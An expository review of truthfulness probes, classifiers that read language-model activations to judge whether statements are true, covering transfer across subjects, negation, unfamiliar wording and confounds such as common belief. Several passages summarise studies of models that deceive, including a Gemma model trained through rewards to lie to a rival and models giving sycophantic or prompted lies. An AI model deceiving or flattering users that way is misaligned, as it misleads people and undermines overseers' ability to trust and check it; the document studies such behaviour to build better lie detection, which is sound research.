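# How Reliable Truthfulness Probes Are Across Subjects, Languages and Populations

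## What a truthfulness probe is and how false beliefs can reach it

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether a statement is true. A researcher records some of the numbers the model computes while processing the statement, and the probe turns them into a score. Interest in such probes grew from 2022 onwards because a model's answers are a poor guide to the information inside it. Models produce falsehoods fluently, and the same model may answer a question correctly in one context and wrongly in another. A probe that worked in general could flag invented facts and deception even when nobody has the correct answers to check against.

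Researchers disagree about whether any probe works that way, because the model learned from text whose writers are sometimes wrong, and the probe learned from statements that people sorted into true and false. A high score may therefore correlate with truth, what writers often repeat, what one population believes, or what a prompt told the model to say. These nearly always agree on easy statements, such as the locations of cities, so ordinary tests do not tell them apart. Almost all the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users of a closed commercial model cannot see its activations.

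### How a probe reads a statement

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then updates every token's vector at each of its layers, often several dozen, partly using information from earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

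Information flows only forward through the sentence. In "The earth is round", the activation over "The" holds nothing about the words after it, while the one over "round" can draw on every earlier word. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains that researchers usually read the last token for this reason. They choose a fairly late layer on the assumption that a model has to work out grammar and meaning before it can determine whether a sentence is true.

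Researchers differ in which activations they probe, and the choice affects the results. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses activations over the full stop after the statement, because activations over the last word sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that those ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) fits a separate probe to every attention head, one of the parallel parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The probe on the best head in LLaMA-7B was 83.3% accurate, while those on many other heads did no better than guessing.

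To build a probe, a researcher runs a list of labelled statements through the model, records the activation x for each, and looks for a truth direction θ, the direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. A logistic probe has the form

p(x) = σ(θ·x + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ·x is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, c is a constant, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and c until p comes close to 1 for statements labelled true and to 0 for those labelled false. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) follows the common current practice of adding a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, if a straight boundary can separate the examples perfectly, the direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups.

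A difference-of-means probe needs no such fitting. It averages the activations of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻) and takes

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, with p(x) = σ(θ·x) once the overall mean has been subtracted from the data.

Marks and Tegmark recommend using the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements because logistic regression can tilt its direction to avoid interference from another feature, even one that varies independently of truth. Averaging cancels out such a feature, but not one that correlates with truth in the training examples, because the two means then differ in that feature too.

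*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to train a probe without labels. The method pairs each question with both "Yes" and "No" and searches for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities adding up to 1. A second term in the training objective pushes the smaller probability towards 0, since otherwise the probe could assign 0.5 to everything. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic probes trained with labels.

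### Accuracy, thresholds and AUROC

A probe gives each statement a score and classifies the statement as true if the score is above a threshold. The threshold is usually p = 0.5, which is equivalent to θ·x + c = 0. Accuracy is the share of statements the probe classifies correctly. With equal numbers of true and false statements, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a probe trained on plain sentences that ranked true above false with an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B after the researchers moved the sentences into a chat format. A value near 0 means the ranking is reversed. Flipping the probe's sign turns an AUROC of a into 1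 − a, so a reversed probe is still informative to someone who knows it needs flipping.

The two measures can differ widely. If a probe scores every statement on some subject too high, it may rank those statements perfectly and still classify all the false ones as true.

### One claim on its way to a verdict

A misconception is a false claim that many people believe and that therefore often appears in writing as if it were true. One example is the claim that medieval scholars thought the Earth was flat. Educated writers of the period generally took the Earth to be round, but the claim is still common in popular histories and in jokes about the Middle Ages. Corrections of it are also common.

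Training on this text then rewards the model for predicting the next token, whether or not the passage is right, and Burns and colleagues point out that such imitation can teach the model common misconceptions. The model may also represent separately that people say something and that it is untrue. Li and colleagues looked for such a split with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people get wrong because of false beliefs, and found probe accuracy 40 percentage points above the accuracy of LLaMA-7B's own answers. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, since it was trained on labelled answers from the same benchmark and the model was not.

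Someone then labels the claim, or others like it, as training examples for the probe. That person may know the history or may share the misconception. Finally, the probe classifies the claim. It could classify it as "true" for three different reasons.

In a *model error*, the probe correctly reads a model belief that is false. "Model belief" is a working label for what a model treats as true in its answers, reasoning and activations, and makes no claim about minds. The remedy is to correct the model or check its beliefs against another source. Retraining the probe to classify such claims as false would make it more accurate but less informative about the model. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and announcing the opposite. The man's forecasts are good and depend entirely on his uncle, but they are not his uncle's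 opinions.

In a *confound*, the model is right about a statement, but the probe has learned to detect something that accompanied truth in its training examples, such as being widely repeated, instead of truth itself. The remedy is new training examples that include true statements without that property and false statements with it.

A *label error* is an example whose label is wrong or contested. Levinstein and Herrmann found that a widely used set of scientific facts includes "Humans have five senses", which is not clearly true. Adding more examples from the same labellers makes the problem worse. The remedy is to correct the label or, if informed people disagree, to drop the statement or record whose judgement the label expresses.

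The probe's verdict alone is not enough to tell which of these has happened. Comparing it with the read-out, which is the model's own answer taken from the probabilities of its answer tokens, can help. If the read-out is also "true", a model error is more likely, though a tendency to repeat common claims could produce both the answer and the probe score.

### A worked example with two features

A small calculation shows how a confound takes over a probe that makes no mistakes in training. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let b be +1 if people commonly believe it and −1 if they do not. Suppose the activation holds just two numbers,

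x = (t, k·b),

where k says how strongly common belief shows up in comparison with truth.

Suppose that t and b always agree in training: every true example is believed and every false one disbelieved. Then all true examples sit at (1, k) and all false ones at (−1, −k). The widest gap between two points runs along the line that joins them, so the maximum-margin direction is (1, k), and the score is

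1·t + k·(k·b) = t + k²·b.

Belief adds k² to the score because it has size k in the activation and the probe also gives it a weight of k. With k = 2, an ordinary truth scores 1 + 4 = 5. A believed falsehood scores −1 + 4 = 3, so the probe, whose threshold is 0, classifies it as true. This happens whenever k is greater than 1. A difference-of-means probe would make the same error because the two means differ in the same direction, (1, k). Penalizing large weights would not help either, because it shortens the weight vector without changing its direction.

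Misconceptions sit at (−1, k). If they are added to the training set and correctly labelled false, they become the false examples closest to (1, k). The two points differ only in truth, so the widest gap runs along the first coordinate and the direction becomes (1, 0), with all the weight on t. If the labellers share the misconceptions and mark them true, all the weight goes on b, by the same reasoning. The table gives the scores for k = 2.

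| Statement | Activation | t and b always agree in training | Misconceptions added, labelled false | Misconceptions added, labelled true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Misconception | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Truth that few believe | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Ordinary falsehood | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 | −2 |

In the column where t and b always agree, AUROC can also hide the probe's errors. On a test of ordinary truths against misconceptions, every truth scores 5 and every misconception scores 3, so the AUROC is a perfect 1 even though the probe calls every misconception true. If the ordinary truths are replaced with truths that few people believe, which score −3, the AUROC drops to 0. In the last column, measured accuracy would be 100% on a test set marked by the same labellers.

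The first coordinate is actually the model's own classification of the statement, which equals t only where the model is right. If the model classifies a misconception as true, the activation is (1, 2), the same as for an ordinary truth, so no choice of weights can separate the two.

With noisy activations, the repaired probe will make more mistakes on ordinary statements, because giving up belief as a cue narrows the gap between true and false examples from about 4.5 to 2. The repair also takes more data than in the maximum-margin case, where a single misconception is enough. A difference-of-means probe with k = 2 and a threshold midway between the two means classifies misconceptions as false only when they make up more than half of the false examples.

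Jayabahu found the same pattern in real activations, except that the probe tracked the answer the task prescribed instead of common belief. In his game, a model is supposed to tell an ally a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, which he calls perfect aliasing, so training on those trials cannot determine which of the two a probe reads. With a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to deceive the rival every time, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, though they had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also states the bit outright, so these probes may be reading a retained copy of it. The experiment shows that the truth can still be present in the activations when a probe's score is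 reversed, but it is weaker evidence about facts that a model must recall or work out.

### What high accuracy leaves open

Levinstein and Herrmann generalized this worry. A probe needs training and test statements that people can label with confidence, which rules out claims such as "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices". Among the statements that remain, many other properties coincide or nearly coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to verify online, being true and commonly believed, being accepted by the scientific community, or being either true or believed by most Westerners. A probe that detected any of these would pass the test just as well, so passing does not show that a probe detects truth. Researchers can refine the examples to exclude some of these properties, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that researchers cannot exclude them all and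 still label the statements correctly. These properties may diverge from truth when nobody knows the answer, which is when people most want a probe.

They also had evidence, since probes that scored well on plain sentences failed on negated ones. In an even clearer example from Jayabahu, two probes on Llama-3.1-8B both classified held-out ally trials perfectly but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

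The argument also applies to probes trained without labels. The unsupervised method requires only that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, and "true and commonly believed" meets that requirement together with its negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency structure the method relies on.

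The best reply is that each rival is a definite hypothesis that can be tested. If a probe tracks common belief, it will classify the flat-Earth story as true, and historians can easily supply the correct label. Similarly, someone who suspects that an image classifier recognises cows by the grass can test it on a picture of a cow on sand. Researchers only need to rule out the properties that would cause errors where the probe will be used. Interventions strengthen the reply. When Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements, the models became more likely to label those statements true. A by-product of truth that had no effect on the models' output would not explain this result.

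The interventions are weaker evidence than they seem, though. They count against properties that the model ignores, but the model may use common belief. If it answers partly from what people usually say, pushing its activations along a "commonly said" direction would also change its answers. Marks and Tegmark accept that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", and even a direction fitted to likely and unlikely text changed the answers in their experiments. The reply is therefore good for misconceptions that experts have settled, but it helps little on contested subjects, where people dispute the labels needed to separate truth from these alternatives.

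*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) later proposed further criteria for calling a direction belief-like, all of them matters of degree. The first is accuracy on questions where the model ought to know the answer. The others are coherence (rewording a sentence should not change its score), use (the model should rely on the direction in producing its output) and uniformity. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) links similar criteria to particular tests. For example, moving an activation along the direction should change the probability of answers such as "no", but not that of "elephant".

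Practical use of a probe depends mostly on uniformity, which means that the same direction, read the same way, works for every subject. A probe validated on settled facts about cities or numbers can then detect false beliefs elsewhere. If the direction reverses or disappears when the subject changes, we can't infer the probe's accuracy on other subjects from its accuracy on settled facts.

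## Probes trained on one subject and tested on another

To find out whether a truth direction is the same for different kinds of statements, researchers train a probe on one kind and test it, unchanged, on another. They call how well it works on the second kind transfer. Early experiments with simple facts found good transfer, while later ones with harder questions and with lies often found very little. Most of these results are compatible, because the experiments differ in what counts as true, which layer the probe reads and whether the training data include the test subject. The experiments don't settle how well a probe trained on many subjects works on a subject absent from its training data.

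### Transfer between simple facts

Marks and Tegmark gave each of their main datasets a single topic and sentence pattern. The statements in one dataset place cities in countries, those in another give English meanings for Spanish words, and those in two more compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Other datasets negate these statements with "not" or join two of them with "and" or "or". Marks and Tegmark chose the wrong countries in the false city statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones, so a probe could not improve by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true.

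In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. The two subjects share almost no vocabulary, so a quirk of wording is unlikely to explain the result. The direction separating true from false statements was opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons in the 13B model, but the same for both in the 70B model.

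The probes might still have responded to how likely a text is. The probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement about a city correlates with its truth at 0.85. For negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark trained a comparison probe on 10,000 pieces of non-factual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. This probe did worse than chance on datasets where probable statements tend to be false, so likelihood alone cannot explain the accuracy of the truth probes.

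It did surprisingly well, though, when they added its direction to the activations for a statement. In this test they showed the model two labelled Spanish translations and then a new one, and asked whether it was true. They scaled the direction so that the average false statement would get the probe score of the average true one. Let D be the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", averaged over statements. The effect on false statements is

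(D for false statements after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

A value of 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13B model, a difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, and the direction from likely text scored 0.70. For making the model call true statements false, the values were 0.97 and 0.54.

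The choice of test statements probably explains part of this, as Marks and Tegmark suggest. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish translations, so a direction for either would push the answers the same way. Marks and Tegmark could check for probability using the negated sentences, where it diverges from truth. They had no dataset that separated common belief from truth, so they could not rule out common belief as an explanation.

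### Why negation reverses a probe

Levinstein and Herrmann had found that probes trained on plain sentences failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions instead of one. They approximate the activation for a statement as

x ≈ μ + τ·g + τ·p·s.

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, and s is a polarity-sensitive direction that points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

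The formula shows when a probe will fail. Among affirmative sentences, true and false activations differ by 2(g + s), so a difference-of-means probe trained only on these has a direction proportional to g + s. Among negated sentences they differ by 2(g − s). The gap this probe finds between true and false negated sentences is therefore proportional to

(g + s)·(g − s) = |g|² − |s|².

The probe ranks negated sentences correctly if g is longer than s, and in reverse if s is longer. If the two are equally long, it can't separate true negated sentences from false ones on average. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences cancels s and leaves g.

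Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. True and false statements separated along g with an AUROC of 0.98 when affirmative and negated statements were pooled, while the AUROC along s was near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones. They then trained probes on both kinds of statement from five of six topics and tested them on the sixth. Logistic probes averaged 94.6% accuracy. The topics included chemical symbols, classes of animals and the home countries of inventors, so this is good evidence of transfer between simple facts.

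The balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities almost perfectly ranked other true statements of this kind above false ones. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated versions, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

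Their measurements fit the formula well, since the share of truth-related variance that a direction explains roughly follows its squared length. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of this variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied in a closely related model, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of truth in language models.

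The early feature may be what Marks and Tegmark call close association. "Paris" and "France" are associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a probe that detects the association will be right about affirmative sentences and wrong about negated ones. Someone who chose a layer only by accuracy on the training subject could easily end up with such a probe.

### From simple statements to questions and answers

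Transfer was much worse when researchers moved from templates to ordinary question sets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common false beliefs. The probe was 82.3% accurate on other TruthfulQA questions in LLaMA-2-7B-chat. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 63.0%, and using the answer's probability gave 56.0%. The probe's average accuracy fell to 54.4% on eight other datasets, which covered factual questions, summaries and story endings. This was about nine points below asking the model.

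Liu and colleagues then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on eight datasets from three other kinds. Average accuracy on the test datasets rose to about 70%, compared with 64.8% for asking the model. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. Accuracy varied widely between test datasets, with a difference-of-means probe reaching 82.6% on a set of science questions but only 58.5% on Natural Questions, a general question-answering set.

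Some of the accuracy lost on new datasets could come from the threshold rather than the ranking. Bürger and colleagues found that affirmative and negated statements need somewhat different thresholds even when one direction ranks both well. A few labelled examples from the new dataset might fix a similar problem.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, were more pessimistic. They used seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred fairly well between three sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed between these and the biology or mathematics sets. Probes trained on six sets still transferred poorly to the seventh. A weighted sum of the six learned directions, with weights optimised on labelled examples from the seventh set, also did worse than a probe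 trained directly on that set. A more complex classifier made of 16 small neural networks did no better.

Azizian and colleagues tried to ensure that a probe would accept at most 30% of the wrong answers in an unseen dataset. With the default threshold, it accepted 34% on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. A cautious statistical correction lowered the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

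Azizian and colleagues labeled their data differently from the earlier experiments. Marks and Tegmark gave the model finished statements to read, but Azizian and colleagues let the model answer each question and used another language model to judge whether the answer was right. If a model gives a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, its activations may not represent the answer as false. A probe can then predict the error only from indirect signs, such as uncertainty or the question's difficulty, which may well differ between arithmetic and biology. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about detecting a model's mistakes than about how the model represents statements it knows to be false.

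### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested both sides of this question in one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They collected statements of five types:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water;
- logical, such as the rule that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C;
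- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor";
- ethical, which are judgements about whether an action is wrong.

Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 within each domain, and probes trained on one of the five types of statement transferred well to the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements reached 0.99 on empirical ones.

They then tested two kinds of lie. In sycophantic lies, the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. To collect these, they recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked the same questions again with a biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, the new answer counted as a lie. For "expectation-inverted" lies, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then counted as a lie because it went against the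 user's request.

Probes trained on the five types of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these lies. A probe trained on sycophantic lies reached 0.60 on definitional statements, and one trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth.

The 0.28 is more informative than the 0.55, although it is lower. In the expectation-inverted data, the "honest" examples are false sentences, so a probe that learned to detect literal falsehood from them would rank ordinary statements in reverse. Flipping the probe's sign gives 0.72, so it did learn something about literal truth. The 0.55 is harder to explain. On these labels, an ordinary truth probe should score near 0 if it kept tracking literal truth under the dishonest prompt, and near 1 if it tracked obedience to the prompt. A value near the middle suggests that the prompt disturbed the feature the probe relied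 on.

How well probes transfer from facts to sycophantic lies also depends on the model's training. Ying and colleagues compared Llama-70B before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes trained on the four non-ethical truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before post-training and 0.62 after it. Ying and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen models, but only when they penalized large probe weights more strongly. A transfer result from one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

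### How to compare two truth directions

Researchers often explain poor transfer by comparing the directions of two probes. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. Azizian and colleagues found that most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5 and described them as nearly orthogonal. That description is too strong for a value such as 0.4, because two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of the activations they used, nearly always have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

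A larger problem is that the cosine gives every dimension the same weight, while activations vary mostly along a few. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively fill fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions without this having any noticeable effect on their scores. They therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

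cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

Suppose activations have two independent coordinates, with variances 100 and 0.01, and two probes have weights a = (1, 10) and b = (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 100)/101 = −0.98, so they seem to be almost exact opposites. If each coordinate is weighted by its variance, the similarity becomes (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98. The probes give nearly the same scores because the coordinate on which they disagree hardly varies.

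Across pairs of domains, a straight line fitted to the new measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues leave the theory behind this fit to future work, but part of the reason follows from the formula. It divides the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test statements by the product of their standard deviations, so the measure is the ordinary correlation between the scores. If probe b classifies the test domain almost perfectly, a probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of b must also do well.

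The measure needs a good probe for the test domain, and training one takes labelled examples from that domain. So although it explains transfer well where labels exist, it can't forecast how a probe will do on a subject for which nobody has labels. Low ordinary cosines, including those that Azizian and colleagues report, are weak evidence that two tasks have separate representations of truth.

### One general direction or several added together

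When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their domains, including both kinds of lie, it did about as well on each domain as the best probe for that domain. They conclude that a general direction exists but that training on one domain fails to find it.

A simple calculation shows why this result is not enough to establish a shared truth feature. Suppose that in each domain i, true statements sit at +dᵢ and false ones at −dᵢ around the domain's average, and that the vectors for different domains are all at right angles. The domains then have nothing in common. Now take the sum of all the vectors as the probe's direction:

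θ = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

A true statement in domain i scores θ·dᵢ = |dᵢ|² and a false one scores −|dᵢ|², so the probe classifies statements perfectly in every training domain. In a new domain at right angles to all of these, every statement scores 0. Azizian and colleagues found something close to this pattern. Summing the weights of seven separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets, and both were only slightly worse than a dedicated probe for each dataset.

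This explanation cannot fully explain the results for the five types of truth, because a probe trained on one type already works on the others. It could still explain the results for the lies, because the joint probe was trained on examples of both kinds. The joint probe also doesn't detect literal truth, since doing well on the expectation-inverted lies requires it to rank true sentences below false ones when the prompt calls for dishonesty and above them otherwise.

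Ying and colleagues examined what the five types share using concept erasure, which changes the activations so that no linear probe can recover a chosen label. They erased the truth labels for one type, trained new probes on the others and tested transfer again. The new probes were still accurate on their own type, but now transferred to some types and failed on others. This fits a mixture in which different groups of types share different directions. Erasing a single direction shared by all five would have made all the new probes fail, and there would have been no transfer in the first place if each type had only its own direction.

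In a second procedure, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction v from the activations and trained a new one, repeating this several times. With v scaled to length 1, each removal replaces an activation x with x − (v·x)v. The first five directions were all accurate across domains, and the first had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test about concealed insider trading. After they had removed the shared directions, probes trained on a single domain were still accurate on that domain but close to chance on the others. Bürger and colleagues had seen the same pattern on a smaller scale. After they removed both g and s, a direction still separated true from false statements about cities, but it did not work for other topics.

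These leftover directions may reflect something other than truth. If the false statements in one dataset share a distinctive style, a probe can learn that style, which will not transfer to other datasets. Ying and colleagues had a language model write four of their five sets of statements, and they acknowledge that this may have introduced such a style.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On 1,024 factual questions, they measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Adding a domain-specific direction increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while adding the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, since a change of 0.05 shifts the odds between the two answers by only about 5%. The general direction came partly from sycophancy data, so this is a poor test of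 whether a general direction for facts would work. They suggest that the joint probe may combine several specific directions, and that the model uses only those.

### Counting, arithmetic and the form of the question

The difficulty of a statement can limit transfer even when its subject stays the same. Poulis and colleagues built tests about the locations of cities and varied how much work it takes to check a statement. One set contains sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". Probes trained on these two-city lists were almost perfect on similar lists, but on lists of five cities their AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists.

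Performance dropped when the lists went from two cities to three, but fell little further with four or five. This suggests that the difficulty comes from counting rather than the length of the list, because a model can check a two-city list without counting, by comparing two separate facts. Probes trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", also did much worse on sums with two operations and worse still with three.

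The wording around a statement also mattered. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts about cities, the truth directions under the two formats were almost orthogonal by the ordinary cosine. Leaving out "Answer" gave directions close to those for bare statements, so the opening question alone doesn't explain the change in direction. Probes trained on two-operation sums transferred only weakly to simple facts when the model saw bare statements, but averaged an AUROC of 0.96 when a prompt asked for a judgement.

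### Whether the findings conflict

The table compares the six experiments. Percentages are accuracies and decimals are AUROCs, so the two should not be compared directly.

| Experiment | What the labels describe | Where the probe reads | Result when the test subject is absent from training | Result when it is included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Simple statements supplied to the model | A middle layer | Over 95% from number comparisons to Spanish words | Not compared here |
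| Bürger and colleagues | Simple statements, affirmative and negated | Layer 12 | 94.6% on a topic left out | Not compared here |
| Liu and colleagues | Answers and texts supplied to the model | Selected attention heads | 54.4% after training on TruthfulQA, about 70% after 41 datasets | 79.1% |
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own answers | The last layer, or three quarters of the way up | Large drops on most datasets | Slightly below a dedicated probe |
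| Ying and colleagues | Simple statements and two kinds of lie | Layer 33 | 0.99 from definitions to empirical facts, about 0.55 from truths to lies | Close to the best single-domain probe |
| Poulis and colleagues | Statements of increasing difficulty | Every layer | 0.57 from two-city to five-city lists | 0.82 |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing results obtained under different test conditions. Probes transfer well between short statements that the model can check by recalling a fact, but less well to counting, the model's own answers and lies told to please a user. Nearly every experiment that includes the test subject in training finds a linear probe that works reasonably well. The choice of layer explains why some probes fail on negated sentences, but it doesn't explain the results of Azizian and colleagues, which were similar at both layer depths.

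Azizian and colleagues conclude that a model has several "geometries of truth" that cannot be reconciled, while Liu and colleagues see evidence for a universal one. The first conclusion goes too far, because a single probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well on each as a probe trained on that dataset alone. Six training datasets may also be too few, since Liu and colleagues saw steady gains up to 41. The second conclusion is optimistic given an accuracy of 70% on balanced data, where guessing gives 50%. The best test would hold out whole domains, including kinds of lie, from a collection about as large as Liu and colleagues' and report AUROC for each domain.

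### What a transfer score shows about a model

A low transfer score shows that a particular probe is unreliable on a new subject, but not that the model lacks the information. On the five-city lists, for example, a probe trained on two-city lists was close to guessing, although another linear probe could recover much of the answer from the same activations. A low score also doesn't rule out a common direction, because training on one subject may produce a mixture of a common direction and a local one, as with g + s.

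An AUROC near 0 on the new subject, as in the early layers with negated sentences, means that the probe's direction only needs a change of sign, while an AUROC near 0.5 means that the direction carries little usable information about that subject. Low accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

If a probe trained on the new subject also fails, the model may not have computed the answer. With the prompt "Is the following correct?", probes trained on three-operation sums had an AUROC of only 0.59 on other such sums. Poulis and colleagues did not measure whether the models could solve these sums, and they read only the final token. The models may have been unable to solve the sums, or the information may have been present elsewhere or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Comparing the probe with the model's read-out on the same sums would help distinguish these explanations.

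A high transfer score does not prove that a probe detects truth, because two subjects can share a confound as well as a truth direction. Ying and colleagues, for example, generated their empirical statements by asking a language model for basic, widely known and uncontroversial facts. A probe that detected common belief could transfer from these statements to ones about definitions or famous novels without losing accuracy.

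## Unfamiliar wording and common misconceptions

The true statements used to train a probe are usually also well known and conventionally worded, so the probe may depend on familiarity without anyone noticing. Researchers can check this by rewording claims in unfamiliar ways, or by choosing familiar claims that are false, such as common misconceptions. Experiments show that unfamiliar wording makes true and false statements harder to tell apart, though the size of the effect is unclear. Most of the evidence on misconceptions concerns models' answers and does not show how a probe trained on ordinary facts would classify them.

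### Changing the wording but not the truth

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements from four datasets: simple true-or-false sentences, the exam questions of MMLU, the science questions of OpenBookQA, and TruthfulQA. They paired each question with a right or wrong candidate answer. Then they added one to five typing errors, inserted stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, or rearranged clauses into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. They also machine-translated the statements into French and Spanish, and negated them, which makes true statements false and false ones true.

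They measured how unfamiliar the result was by its perplexity. For a text of N tokens u₁, …, u_N, this is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens) ),

where P is the probability the model gives to each token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick each token from ten equally likely ones. Most developers don't publish their training text, so perplexity stands in for a direct count. For OLMo, a family of models with public training data, Haller and colleagues could check the substitute. Versions of the true-or-false statements with higher perplexity contained word sequences that were rarer in the training text (a correlation of −0.69 over 12 versions).

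They tested ten models with three methods: a linear probe, a nonlinear probe (a small neural network), and a read-out of the probability the model gave to "correct" rather than "incorrect" after six worked examples. They trained new probes on each altered version instead of reusing the ones trained on clean text, so a drop in AUROC means that the information became harder to extract even with retraining. In practice, a probe would be trained on clean text and not retrained, and its AUROC would probably drop at least as much.

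In Llama 3.1 8B, the nonlinear probe started with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.98, depending on the dataset. All three methods started at 0.96 or higher on the simple statements. AUROC then fell on every dataset as perplexity rose.

The truth signal gets weaker when statements are worded strangely, but this isn't evidence that the probes had been detecting familiar wording all along. Haller and colleagues altered true and false statements in the same ways, so strange wording doesn't indicate whether a statement is true. Some of the weakening may come from changes in meaning, since a single wrong letter turns "Iran" into "Iraq" and can make a true sentence false. Haller and colleagues would have preferred natural but unusual paraphrases, which are hard to produce automatically without changing the meaning.

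Models' answers depend on wording too. In *TruthEval*, Khatun and Brown (2024) asked Mistral-7B about each statement in several different ways. The model confirmed a claim about the consistency of Canadian butter when asked whether it was true, but denied it when the prompt said that the user believed it. They give examples but no rate, so it's unclear how common such reversals are.

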